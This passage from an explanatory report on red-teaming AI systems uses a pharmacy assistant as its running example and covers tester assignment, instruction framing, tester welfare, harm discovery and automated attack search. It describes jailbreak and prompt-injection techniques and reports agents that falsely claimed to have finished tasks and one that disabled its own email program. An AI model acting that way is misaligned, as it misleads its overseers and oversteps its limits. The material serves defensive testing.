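| Another customer's prescriptions | 30 | Security specialist, 20; staff who know the database, 10 |
| Help with forging a prescription | 15 | In-house pharmacists |
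| Insulting or stereotyped replies | 10 | Paid testers from varied backgrounds |
| Exploratory testing | 50 | Customers, 30; branch staff, 20 |

### Assigning each tester a combination

One way to keep testers from all trying the same things is to tell each of them what to test. In STAR, a method developed at Google DeepMind, a program writes the instructions by filling in a template with up to five details. The instructions name the rule the tester should get the model to break, how hard to push, and the kind of use to imitate, such as looking up information. If the rule concerns hate speech or stereotypes, they also name a group defined by race, gender or both. They ask the tester to choose a topic before starting.

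Weidinger and colleagues used the method in January 2024 to collect 8,360 conversations from 225 paid testers. Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If the ratings differed by two points or more, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. Medical professionals rated the medical conversations, fact-checkers rated those about public affairs, and members of the targeted group normally rated attacks on it.

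Matching the judges to the targeted group made a difference. Judges from the group found that the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for judges outside it. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. (The paper's text gives a combined rate of 30% for outsiders, but its table gives 39%, which is much closer to the separate figures.) Matching the attackers to the group had no significant effect on their success. A team that can match only some of its people should therefore start with the judges.

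Assigning combinations also revealed a pattern that free exploration could easily have missed. The model was more likely to produce stereotypes about some groups of women of colour than about white men, even though it was no more likely to produce hateful or stereotyped replies about one race or one gender than another.

Weidinger and colleagues compared their conversations with samples from Anthropic's crowd and DEF CON, and concluded that open-ended instructions had not produced wider coverage than their detailed ones. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the three exercises used different models, people and tasks. A fourth sample, of conversations in which real users had reported undesired behaviour, is more worrying. In that sample, 30% of conversations fell into a group concerned with advice and recommendations, compared with between 0.4% and 1.3% in the three red-teaming samples.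 Some of the users' complaints were probably about unhelpful replies rather than harmful ones, but the gap is still very large, and it matters for the pharmacy assistant because its whole job is to give advice.

Detailed assignments use up conversations quickly. At ten conversations an hour, the pharmacy's 60 hours of testing for missing warnings yield 600 conversations. If the team crosses six pairs of medicines with five kinds of customer and four ways of asking, it has 120 combinations and five conversations for each. The team can still compare the pairs of medicines, which get 100 conversations each, but five conversations are too few to learn much about any one combination. Adding a second language would halve the number of conversations per combination.

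A person can also keep only so many details in mind, which is why STAR stopped at five. Specialists may work worse under such instructions, and Weidinger and colleagues suggest giving them the combinations as starting points. The security specialist attacking the pharmacy's leaflet store should probably have a goal and the freedom to choose how to pursue it.

### An early model, a safeguarded model or the finished product

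Testers can only find failures in the version of the system they are given. The table summarizes the advantages and drawbacks that Ahmad and colleagues describe for four kinds of access.

| Version | What testing can show | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | What the model might do if nothing restrained it | It is hard to use, may not show its full abilities, and will change before release |
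| Model with some safeguards | Whether its refusals hold, and what further training has enabled it to do | Its safety still differs from that of the product |
| Full system before release | Whether the filters around the model hold | It may lack the monitoring and enforcement that will operate after release |
| Released product | How everything works together, including connected tools | Users may meet the failures first |

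Early testing is most valuable to the developer, who can still change the training. It also suits open-ended searches for new risks, because refusals and filters do not get in the way. But a short list of failures may only mean that the early model was not capable enough to do anything dangerous.

The pharmacy rents its model and will rarely see an early version, but it can switch its own filter off. Suppose 200 attempts produce 12 failures with the filter off, and the same attempts produce 2 with it on. The filter seems to stop most of the failures, and the 12 indicate what customers would face if it broke or somebody bypassed it. A team that tested only with the filter on would not know whether the model rarely failed or the filter was stopping nearly all of its failures.

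The means of access also affects what testers can find. A direct connection to the model lets them send the same request hundreds of times, while the public website shows them what a customer would see. Weidinger and colleagues did not let their testers upload documents, so the testers could not have found problems caused by instructions hidden in a file. If the pharmacy's customers can upload a photograph of a prescription, its testers need to be able to upload one too.

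The team also has to decide how much to tell the testers about the safeguards. Explaining them saves a specialist days of guesswork about facts that a patient attacker might eventually work out anyway. But it may also steer testers towards the weaknesses the developers already had in mind. The pharmacy could therefore brief its security specialist fully and tell the exploratory testers nothing about the safeguards.

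### How the instructions change the result

Until recently, there was little direct evidence about how much the wording of the instructions matters. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found that their instructions varied in thirteen ways. Some were a single line and others several hundred words. Some listed categories of harm with criteria for each, while others never explained what counted as harmful. The time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

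They then ran an experiment with language models in place of human testers. They started with five sets of instructions that organisations, including Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, had written for people. A language model rewrote each set for three domains of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to a person's autonomy) at three levels of specificity, producing 45 sets. The lowest level named only the domain, the middle one named a subdomain, and the highest added one specific harm.

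The same language model then wrote 100 attacks for each set, and a standard program refined them against five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Some replies were unusable, which left 20,812 for analysis. Another model scored each reply out of 10 and counted 6 or more as a success.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% | Experimental |
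| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% | Observational |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% | Observational |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% | Observational |

Feffer and colleagues tested the effects of specificity and domain experimentally, varying both while keeping the attacker and method the same. They did not assign the other three features. Examples and definitions came with the original five sets of instructions, and the researchers measured length after the rewriting. Five sets are too few to rule out that those with examples worked better for some other reason, such as their tone or the tactics they suggested.

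The average for specificity also hides differences between types of harm. For physical harm, the attack success rate fell steadily from 14.6% to 12.5% as the instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. Against one well-guarded target, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions mentioned only physical harm in general, but about 5% succeeded when they were more specific. This is probably because naming a grave harm outright triggers the model's refusals. These results don't justify making instructions always vague or always precise.

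Feffer and colleagues also compared the effect of the testers' instructions with the effect of the model being tested. A typical change in the risk domain testers were asked to explore shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, and a typical change of model shifted them by about 1.31. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so increasing them by these factors would raise a 17% chance of success to about 20% and 21%, respectively. The difference between the two factors means little because the estimates are based on only three domains and five models. But what testers were asked to look for seems to have mattered nearly as much as which model they attacked. Someone comparing two products using separate red-teaming campaigns could easily mistake a difference in instructions for a difference between the products.

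The patterns also appeared both when a leading commercial model acted as the attacker and when it was the target, which makes them more credible for automated testing. It is unknown whether they hold for human testers. A definition of harm may make an attacking model more cautious or lead it to write requests that trigger refusals, but it might help a human tester understand the task better.

A team doesn't always want a higher success rate. An example can raise the rate by giving attackers a pattern to copy, but this can also make their attacks more alike. The pharmacy could reasonably include one or two examples for its listed targets and leave them out of the exploratory hours. It should give its judges precise definitions of harm, which they need regardless of how those definitions affect attackers. It should also publish, or at least keep, the exact instructions because, as Feffer and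 colleagues argue, a success rate is very hard to interpret without them.

### Protecting the testers

Red-teamers may have to read or view graphic violence, sexual abuse or encouragement to suicide, much as social media content moderators do. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that red-teaming carries a further risk because the tester helps create the material, often by playing someone who wants it. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) calls the skill required an "antagonistic imagination".

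Red-teamers can suffer from being cruel to a computer program. Pendse and colleagues point to an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual learner they knew was unreal. The participants showed physical signs of stress, though less so when the learner communicated only by text. In earlier research, red-teamers reported guilt, nightmares, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts, and some felt worse about themselves as they got better at the job.

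Anthropic's survey was more encouraging. Ganguli and colleagues asked people who reviewed attacks to rate how the work made them feel, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average was 0.31 for "upset" and 1.73 for "attentive". But the survey was optional, and its 49 responses came from 15 people with unusually good conditions. They earned at least $20 an hour, could preview a conversation and skip it, and shared a chat channel with the researchers. The results suggest that reviewing attacks need not be distressing when people have that kind of support.

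Most of the companies described in *Organization Matters* offered testers no formal psychological help. At one of them, men who disliked checking AI-generated pornography moved to other work or left, and managers gradually gave the job to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Crowdworkers may not know what they are agreeing to. *Locating Risk* (2025), based on interviews with 23 people who design these workers' tasks, describes a lack of standard procedures for warning workers and obtaining their consent. In *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), task designers, workers and platform representatives had different expectations about how to communicate the risks.

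Clear warnings, hourly pay, regular breaks and the right to refuse a task cost little and are hard to object to. Pendse and colleagues add measures borrowed from other professions. Actors have routines for stepping out of a role, and a red-teamer could similarly use a separate computer profile for attacks and close it at the end of the session. Testers can meet to discuss how the work felt and what they found, which a confidentiality agreement may still allow. Managers can vary the assignments and employ someone who knows the work well enough to notice when a colleague is struggling. These measures are sensible, but Pendse and colleagues argue for them by analogy and did not test them on red-teamers.

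Protecting testers can also conflict with testing thoroughly. Ganguli and colleagues let workers choose topics within their own tolerance, which is humane but leaves the most disturbing subjects to whoever is willing. STAR assigns subjects, so its testers needed a way to opt out. Its judges who were matched to the targeted group were better at recognising hate speech, but matching also means that people read abuse aimed at their own group. A team that uses matching should tell the judges this beforehand and recruit enough of them that each reads only a little.

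Automated attackers reduce the number of people who have to write such material, but people still have to check the results. Feffer and colleagues used only models as testers and still read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm.

The pharmacy's testers will mostly read bad advice about tablets, which few people would find traumatic. The main exception is the tester who plays a customer thinking of an overdose. That tester should be a volunteer, work in short sessions, and have someone to talk to afterwards. The team should count that time towards the 200 hours.

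## Finding harms that are on no list

The pharmacy's team has set aside 50 of its 200 hours for exploratory testing, which will probably produce dozens of odd replies, most of them trivial. Before the company can recognise and test for a harm revealed by an odd reply, somebody has to notice the reply, work out what it shows and get a decision about it.

### From an odd reply to a named harm

Accounts of the work at OpenAI and Microsoft suggest an eight-step process: exploring freely, keeping a full record, trying to reproduce and vary a failure, grouping it with similar cases, judging who is hurt, naming and defining the harm, deciding on policy, and creating a first set of tests. The following example is invented.

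A branch employee plays a customer who looks after her elderly mother. She asks the assistant about her mother's heart tablets and then about a hay fever remedy for herself. The assistant advises against the remedy because of "your heart tablets", although the tablets are her mother's. The employee alone decides whether to report the reply. Many findings like this one probably go unreported, because the reply looks cautious and the employee may blame her own wording.

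If she does report it, she should record the whole conversation, the version of the system, its settings and filters, and what she was trying to do. OpenAI usually asks its red-teamers for the prompts and replies, a category, a level of risk and notes on how they judged that risk, according to Ahmad and colleagues. A screenshot of the last reply would be useless here, because it would show sensible advice for a heart patient, and only someone who has read the earlier messages can see the mistake. The team lead decides what the report form looks like and should include a "none of these" option, because a form that makes testers choose from a list of known harms can lose the finding.

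The tester and an engineer then try to reproduce the failure. They run the same conversation 20 times, and the assistant confuses the two women three times. If the true failure rate is 15%, five runs would have had a 44% chance of showing no failures, and the pair might have dismissed the report as a fluke. Next they change one thing at a time, such as the medicines or the order of the questions. When the daughter asks about herself first, the assistant sometimes says that her mother can take the remedy too, as if the mother had no heart condition. This error is more dangerous than the original overcautious reply because following the advice could put the mother in hospital.

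The person sorting the findings now looks for similar cases. Another tester, playing a father of two, received the older child's dose for the younger one. The assistant confused two patients in both reports, so they belong to one *failure type*, a group of failures the team counts as the same kind. If the sorter files one under missing warnings and the other under wrong doses, nobody will notice that they share this error.

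A pharmacist judges who could be hurt, and how badly. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), an interview study of people who attack language models, distinguishes the person who prompts a model from the person subjected to the result. Here the daughter prompts the model and the mother takes the tablets, so the person in danger never sees the conversation and cannot question it. A judge who thinks only about the user could easily rate the failure as minor.

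The team lead and the pharmacist then write a name and definition for the harm. "Patient confusion" could mean that the assistant applies one person's age, condition or medicines to somebody else in the same conversation. It would exclude cases where the customer never said whose tablets they were. "Gives bad advice" would be too vague to test. *AuditBench* (2026), which asks AI investigators to find behaviours researchers have planted in models, has a similar standard. It gives "The model is biased" as an example of a bad answer, whereas a good answer describes what the model inserts into its replies.

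The people who set the company's policies then have to decide which examples an existing policy covers and, if none applies, whether to write a new one or change how the model should behave. Ahmad and colleagues describe this as a key challenge after a campaign. The pharmacy may have rules about wrong doses and private records, but none about conversations that concern two people. The head of its online service could require the assistant to ask who each medicine is for, or limit every conversation to one patient.

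A well-documented finding is probably most likely to be abandoned when no policy covers it. Testers can't report it as a violation, and engineers don't know what behaviour to aim for. Writing the missing rule is often nobody's job, so everyone can reasonably wait for someone else to do it. It is hard to know how often this happens, because abandoned findings leave little trace. The company can reduce the risk by naming one person who must decide on the rule by a set date, and by listing findings with no policy separately in the final report.

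Once there is a rule, the testers write the first probes, which are short test conversations aimed at the new harm. They might write 30 conversations about two people, plus ten about one person to check that the assistant does not start asking pointless questions. The developer can later turn the probes into automated tests.

### What testers do when they explore

Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. The interviewees included security testers, professors, an artist and someone who kept the inventory at a cannabis farm. Most attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. One described "a sort of a trance state of trial and error" that could last an hour or two.

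Few of the people in the study worked from a plan. They tried something, looked at the reply, revised their idea of how the model worked and tried again. Most of the non-professionals spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. The study sorts the methods into 12 strategies and 35 techniques, including role-play, invented worlds, requests that escalate gradually, and starting a new conversation when the old one gets stuck. Many of the techniques are now obsolete, as the researchers expected, but people probably still use trial and error in much the same way.

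The interviewees also borrowed constantly from one another's screenshots and posts. A campaign can encourage this by letting exploratory testers see each other's findings as they work, although sharing them from the first hour might lead everyone to try the same thing. Giving testers a goal also helps. One interviewee said he was full of ideas as soon as somebody gave him one, so an instruction like "try to confuse it about who you are" may produce more than "find something wrong".

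Most of them kept poor records. One called his notes "a jumbled mess", and many thought they should have a better system. People who are good at following hunches may struggle to stop and take notes, so the pharmacy should save every exploratory conversation automatically and ask the testers only to mark anything odd.

These interviews are better evidence of how people get past a model's defences than of how they recognise a new kind of harm. The researchers looked first for people active in public discussions of jailbreaks, and 24 of the 28 interviewees were men. Many of the goals the interviewees mentioned, such as drug recipes and tax evasion, were things that developers already wanted their models to refuse.

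Researchers who build collections of attacks also often use "exploration" narrowly. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners, and 20 saw red-teaming as a search through the enormous space of possible prompts. These 20 judged the search by its success rate, coverage and diversity. A team can search that space thoroughly while looking only for the same ten harms.

### Four cases

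GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, could listen to speech and reply in speech. Because this form of interaction was new, OpenAI ran an exploratory testing campaign. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested the model from early March to late June. Ten people started with single exchanges on early versions. By the last phase, 65 people were holding real-time conversations through the phone app. In rare instances, the model replied in an imitation of the user's voice.

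Existing benchmarks would have missed this. To adapt them for speech, OpenAI had a program read the text questions aloud. Except in tests specifically about sound, OpenAI scored only the words of the reply, so a correct answer in the user's own voice would have received full marks.

The new harm was close to one already on the list. OpenAI knew that people could use synthetic voices for fraud, but that threat involved someone who wanted to copy a voice, and in this case nobody wanted to. OpenAI decided that the assistant should speak only in its preset voices, trained the model to use them, and added a program that blocks replies in any other voice. Ahmad and colleagues present this rule partly as a matter of user experience. It is also easier to test than a ban on impersonation, because a program can compare a voice with the approved ones without working out what anyone intended.

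Microsoft's scam test also began with a new ability. Bullwinkel and colleagues thought the latest models might be more persuasive than earlier chatbots, so they considered how a criminal could use that ability. They used a jailbreak to get a model to play a scammer and gave it information about persuasion tactics. They then built an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation by connecting the model to one program that turned its text into natural-sounding speech and another that turned the victim's speech into text.

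The danger came from combining the model with readily available software that let it place fraudulent calls. A benchmark might have included a request to write a fraudulent script, but it would not have revealed this danger. The test was a proof of concept showing that such a system is possible, and it did not measure how many people would lose money to it.

The team tested conversations about distress because, as chatbots became more common and more humanlike, people in trouble were increasingly likely to ask them for advice. Testers played a user who had lost a loved one, one who wanted mental health advice, and one who intended self-harm, each over several turns. A benchmark that scores single replies would not show how such a conversation develops, and it would need a standard for a good reply, which did not yet exist. Bullwinkel and colleagues were still writing one with specialists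 in psychology, sociology and medicine when the testers held these conversations. The standard describes how to set up each scenario, gives examples of acceptable and risky behaviour, and sorts the possible harms to the user by severity.

Gender bias, the subject of the fourth case, was already on most lists of harms. Microsoft's team tested for it because an image generator has to choose a gender whenever an ordinary user doesn't specify one. The testers wrote prompts about people such as "a secretary" and "a boss", sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. A single picture of a male boss is not a failure, so a benchmark that scores pictures one at a time would miss the bias.

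Suppose that 45 of the 50 bosses are men. The generator's underlying rate is then probably between 79% and 96%, which rules out an even split. But an even split may not be the right standard. Some people would prefer the actual share of men among real bosses, and the team has to choose a standard before it can say how large the bias is.

### Ways to prompt discovery

All four cases began with a new capability, a new way of using a model, or a kind of user that earlier tests had not covered. A team can introduce these changes on purpose.

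A new type of input or output is a good place to start, as it was with GPT-4o's voice. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested a model that accepted text and images. It usually refused illegal requests when they were typed but often complied when the instructions were in an image. This was a new route to a known harm, but it suggests that safety training for one type of input may not carry over to another. The pharmacy's testers should spend some of their exploratory hours on photographs of prescriptions.

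Testing in a new language takes more than translating prompts, because its speakers may face harms that are not on the list. Bullwinkel and colleagues want people from different cultures to help redefine what counts as harm. A local tester may know that a medicine's brand name refers to a different drug abroad, which could mislead a customer who has just moved.

Testers can also find harms without tricks, by using a product for its intended purpose as an ordinary user would. Inie and colleagues interviewed a man who had tested a model meant to act as a counsellor. When he told it about his own problems, "nothing crazy", it suggested that he kill himself.

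Long conversations give a model more opportunities to lose track of what someone has said. Their length can also affect how serious a failure is, depending on the kind of failure. Inie and colleagues point out that someone who spends 20 turns goading a model into an insult is unlikely to be shocked by it. But if the model reveals private information after 20 turns, the length of the conversation does not protect the person whose information it is.

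Combinations of tools can produce failures that no tool would produce alone. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents email accounts, a chat server, lasting memory and the freedom to run commands on their own virtual machines. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks using and attacking the agents, which yielded eleven case studies. In one, an agent was supposed to keep something confidential but had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its entire email program without properly checking that the information was gone. In several, agents reported finishing tasks when they had not.

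Shapira and colleagues consider this method well suited to "unknown unknowns" because one concrete example is often enough to prove that a vulnerability exists. They are right, but one example gives little evidence of how common the problem is. They also describe some failed attacks and have published the full chat logs, so readers can see each case in context.

Experts and the people most affected may see harm in a reply that looks kind to everyone else. *DisaBench* (2026), a participatory framework for testing how language models treat disability, has twelve categories of harm. They include encouraging people to hide a disability, giving worse answers once a user mentions one, and describing disabled people with pity or glorification. A general category such as "insulting language" would not cover an admiring reply that treats a disabled person's ordinary life as heroic.

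### Whether people are needed

Bullwinkel and colleagues argued in January 2025 that this work depends on people's expertise, cultural knowledge and emotional intelligence. They thought people were needed to judge all the ways an AI system and its users might interact. The argument about expertise has weakened most since then. They found language models good at recognising hate speech but less reliable at judging content about medicine or cybersecurity, and models have since improved greatly in both fields.

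In direct comparisons, machines have been better than people at reaching known targets. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a study of 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges with fixed goals, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), an automated search covering six categories of threat chosen by the researchers found vulnerabilities at 3.9 times the rate of human experts with the same number of queries. Noticing that a target is missing from the list is a different skill, which these comparisons did not test.

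Much larger and more elaborate tests can have the same limitation. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) uses 7,826 harmful requests, all drawn from documented types of harm. *X-AgentRed* (2026) maps 914 tools and 29,367 links between them, then works backwards from each target harm to find sequences of tools that could cause it. It may well find sequences that no person would think of, but its categories of harm come from earlier work. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), the automated auditors receive a description of the behaviour to look for.

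*AuditBench* comes closer to real discovery because its investigators are not told which behaviour to find. But they do know that there is one and that somebody considers it undesirable, whereas a tester exploring a real product knows neither.

In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to divide red-teaming between people and machines. They argued that red-teaming is most valuable when nobody has defined the failure yet, because a team that can already recognise a failure automatically could filter it out. To look for false statements by GPT-3, they collected a varied sample of its output before settling on labels. Many of the statements they read were vague, obscure or matters of opinion, so they added "neither" to the labels "true" and "false". Contractors then labelled 20,000 statements and put 18% of them in the new category.

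The extra label changed what the attacks found. When the researchers trained an attacking model to produce statements that a ready-made true-or-false classifier would call false, it learned to produce toxic nonsense. When they used a classifier trained on the new labels instead, the attacking model drew out statements on political subjects that often attract misinformation. The sampling and attacks were automated, but it was people who noticed that a category was missing.

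By 2026, a model could propose the categories itself. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a version of Google's Gemini to search 5.7 million Reddit posts for harm from AI, and it found about 575,000. Without an existing taxonomy to start from, the model extracted short descriptions of the problems, merged similar ones and arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories and 47 subcategories.

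The model's taxonomy fully covered 13 of the 24 types of risk on an expert list from MIT, partly covered eight and missed three. It also included harms that the MIT list lacked, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion and the burden on workers whose employers adopt AI too early. Both are specific enough to test for, and a red team might not have thought of them.

This is good evidence that models can group and name harms, but weaker evidence that they can discover them unaided. Reddit users had already experienced and described the problems. People also defined what counted as an AI harm, refined the model's instructions and checked samples of its work. Two researchers who checked the categories the model had assigned to 60 posts agreed with each other only 72% of the time, so the boundaries between categories are unclear even to people.

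The method also favours common complaints. The largest category, user frustration, applied to 45% of the posts. Rowe and colleagues found some posts on subjects that their taxonomy omits, but too few to justify a category. Omitting rare subjects is sensible when mapping public concerns, but it is dangerous for a red team because the most serious failure may appear only once.

Models can therefore take over much of the reading, grouping and naming, and their share will probably grow. People still write the instructions, which Feffer and colleagues argue limit the harms an automated search can find. The policy decision also stays with people, because a model cannot be held accountable to customers if a rule is wrong, even if it might write a better rule about patient confusion than the head of the pharmacy's online service.

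The pharmacy could have a model read every exploratory conversation and suggest groups of similar failures. It should also ask the model to list oddities that fit no group, and pay a pharmacist to read the whole list.

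## Using automated attackers to search more widely

*Automated red-teaming* means using programs, usually other language models, to write the attacks and often to score the replies. A tester who has just seen the pharmacy's assistant confuse a mother with her daughter might try ten more conversations in the next hour, while a program can try thousands overnight. Generating varied attacks is much harder than generating many, because a program rewarded for every success tends to find one attack that works and repeat it.

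### The basic loop and its weakness

Most later methods build on a loop described in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022). An attacker model writes a prompt, the target (the model or system under test) answers it, and a judge scores the answer. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski et al., 2026) explains the simplest version, in which the team generates a very large number of attacks and keeps those the judge marks as successful.

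A stronger version also trains the attacker by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of output that have earned high rewards. Perez and colleagues took their rewards from a classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories. According to Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, this kind of training typically tries to maximise

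average score of the replies − λ × distance from the original model.

The distance, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the attacker's prompts have moved from those an ordinary language model would write. The number λ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this distance. Without the penalty, an attacker can end up writing nonsense that happens to score well.

Suppose an attacker can use two tricks. Role-play succeeds 60% of the time and a false claim of authority 40%. If the attacker uses role-play in a share *p* of its attacks, its average success is 0.4 + 0.2*p*, which is highest when *p* is 1. Training therefore pushes it to repeat role-play and give up false claims of authority entirely, although they exploit a separate weakness the developer needs to know about.

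The distance penalty only reduces this effect. If the original model used both tricks equally often, the best mix is e^(0.2/λ) role-play attacks for every false claim of authority. That is about 2.7 to one when λ is 0.2, and 22,000 to one when λ is 0.02. A high λ keeps the attacks varied, but it also keeps the attacker close to the original model, which was not trained to attack. Wang and colleagues describe the same trade-off in earlier research. Asking a model for attacks produced varied prompts that often failed, while reinforcement learning produced successful prompts that were very similar.

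### Rewarding novelty

One remedy is to reward the attacker for novelty. Hong and colleagues proposed this in 2024 and called it curiosity-driven red-teaming. Wang and colleagues describe the reward as pushing the attacker towards prompts unlike those it has already tried.

The program then needs a way to measure how much a prompt differs from earlier ones. One common measure, Self-BLEU, counts the short sequences of words they share. Another measures how closely two prompts' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their meaning, point in the same direction.

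Neither measure tracks the differences a red team cares about. A customer who falsely claims to be a nurse and one who falsely claims to be a paramedic are using the same trick, though their words may be quite different. Wang and colleagues argue that varied wording or embeddings do not guarantee varied attack styles or harms. Prompts with almost identical wording can also get answers of different quality. A model might answer "Which of these tablets are safe together?" well and "Which of these tablets are unsafe together?" badly, though the questions differ by only two letters.

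The bonus can also become less effective over time. *DiveR-CT* (2024), which introduced a later method for generating varied attacks, found that rewards based on the meaning of past attacks encourage diversity at first but less so as training goes on. One likely reason is that if the bonus depends on average similarity to 10,000 past attacks, repeating a new trick 100 times changes only about 1% of the history, so the attacker's reward barely drops. Padmakumar and colleagues added a diversity reward to their own method. Some training runs produced attackers that were both more varied and more successful, but others collapsed and produced very poor attackers.

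In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) separate choosing a goal from finding a way to reach it. They first generate a varied set of goals, each with an instruction for the attacker and criteria for success. One example goal is to make an AI urge its user to exercise every day, by planting an instruction in text that the AI reads. The attacker is rewarded for meeting that goal's criteria, so it gains nothing from making the AI produce insults instead.

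An attacker could still use a single style of attack for every goal, so Beutel and colleagues also reward it for attacks that differ from its earlier ones.

### An archive of varied attacks

*Rainbow Teaming* stores the best attack of each kind. It adapts MAP-Elites, a 2015 algorithm that keeps a map of good but different solutions to a problem. Samvelyan (2024) presents the method in a doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, and reports that it was used to test and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

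For the pharmacy, the map could be a grid with ten risk categories as rows and ten attack styles as columns. The scores below are invented for illustration.

1. The program puts starting attacks into some of the 100 cells. People can write these, or a model can.
2. It chooses a parent. Suppose this is the attack in the cell for "wrong dose" and "role-play", which scored 0.7 out of 1.
3. It chooses a cell to aim for, such as "another customer's prescriptions" and "role-play", and asks a language model to alter the parent to fit.
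4. It tries the new attack on the assistant.
5. A judge scores the reply. In this case the score is 0.5.
6. It keeps the better attack. The cell already holds one that scored 0.3, so the new attack replaces it. A new attack that scored 0.2 would have gone in the bin, and an empty cell would have accepted either.

The program repeats steps 2 to 6 hundreds or thousands of times. The attacks stay varied because each one competes only with the attack in its own cell. The role-play attack that scored 0.7 cannot replace a weak attack in another column, which may later be the parent of a much stronger one.

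*Coverage* is how much of the space of possible failures a team has examined, under a stated way of dividing that space. If the pharmacy's program fills 85 of the 100 cells, the team can report 85% coverage, but this figure gives no information about categories outside the ten rows. If patient confusion isn't one of those rows, the program could run for a year without targeting it.

The coverage figure also depends on how finely the team divides the space. If the team merged the ten styles into five pairs, coverage would rise without any new tests, because the same 85 attacks would cover between 86% and 100% of the new grid, depending on where the gaps were.

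A filled cell does not always contain a successful attack. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) used a grid of 216 cells, formed from six strategies, six ways of encoding text and six ranges of prompt length. The program filled 36 cells. One target, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not fully comply with any attack, so the archive for that model held only attacks that had drawn at best an ambiguous reply. For this reason, Wang and colleagues also report the sum of the scores in all the cells, which rises only when the attacks get better.

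### Newer archives

Wang and colleagues combined an archive with reinforcement learning. Their grid has 154 cells, one for each combination of 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles. Four attacker models each specialise in some of the styles. The reward is the product of three numbers: the probability that the reply falls into the requested category, the probability that the attack has the requested style, and the harmfulness of the reply. An attack that gets a very harmful reply (0.9), probably in the requested category (0.9), but is unlikely to have the requested style (0.1) receives a reward of only about 0.08. They report gains of about 28% in coverage and 26% in total score over earlier methods.

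*T-MAP* (2026) attacks AI agents. An agent may agree to do something harmful but fail because it calls a tool incorrectly, so the judge sorts attempts into four levels: refused, ended in an error, partly achieved, and fully achieved. Before writing a new attack, one model analyses why the parent attack worked and why the attack in the target cell did not. The program also records which tool calls tend to succeed after which others.

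*T-MAP* ran 300 attacks in each of five environments, including email and a workplace chat service, using an 8 by 8 grid. On average, 57.8% of the final attacks fully achieved their aim, compared with 32.5% for an ordinary archive method modelled on Rainbow Teaming and 1.9% for attacks written in one go. These percentages cover only the best attack in each grid cell. The tests also left out the permission checks and user confirmations that real products often have.

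*T-MAP* also discusses the limits of its own coverage. An attacker could fill most of a grid by presenting one sequence of tool calls in different styles, and the results suggest that this happened to some extent. On average, 57.8% of the 64 cells (about 37) held a fully successful attack, but the program found only about 22 different successful sequences of tool calls per environment. This was still more than the ordinary archive method, which found about 13.

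A grid fixes its rows and columns in advance. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) instead used a program to sort prompts by similarity into groups, or "species". They compared two ways of forming the groups. One assigns each prompt to the group whose best-scoring member it most resembles. The other links neighbouring prompts in chains, so two prompts with little in common can end up in the same group if a series of intermediate prompts connects them.

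Shelar and Desell ran each version ten times, trying 2,000 prompts per run on a small open model. They scored the replies from 0 to 1 with OpenAI's moderation tool. The 50 best prompts typically averaged 0.80 with chains, 0.63 or 0.69 with leaders (depending on how the program measured similarity), and 0.60 with no groups. With only ten runs of each version, the advantage of chains over leaders could be due to chance.

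The top prompts grew more alike in every version as the search went on, so grouping did not solve the problem of repetition. Two versions reached the same score of 0.80 with very different collections, so a team that looked only at the score would have missed the difference. In one, the 21 groups with the highest-scoring prompts covered 20 topics. In the other, 70 high-scoring prompts covered only seven topics, and 34 of them came from the same starting prompt.

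### GPT-Red

OpenAI's GPT-Red is by far the largest published effort (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI trained this attacker with roughly as much computing as it uses for the reinforcement learning of its recent main models. GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, both in users' messages and in the emails, files and web pages that an AI agent reads.

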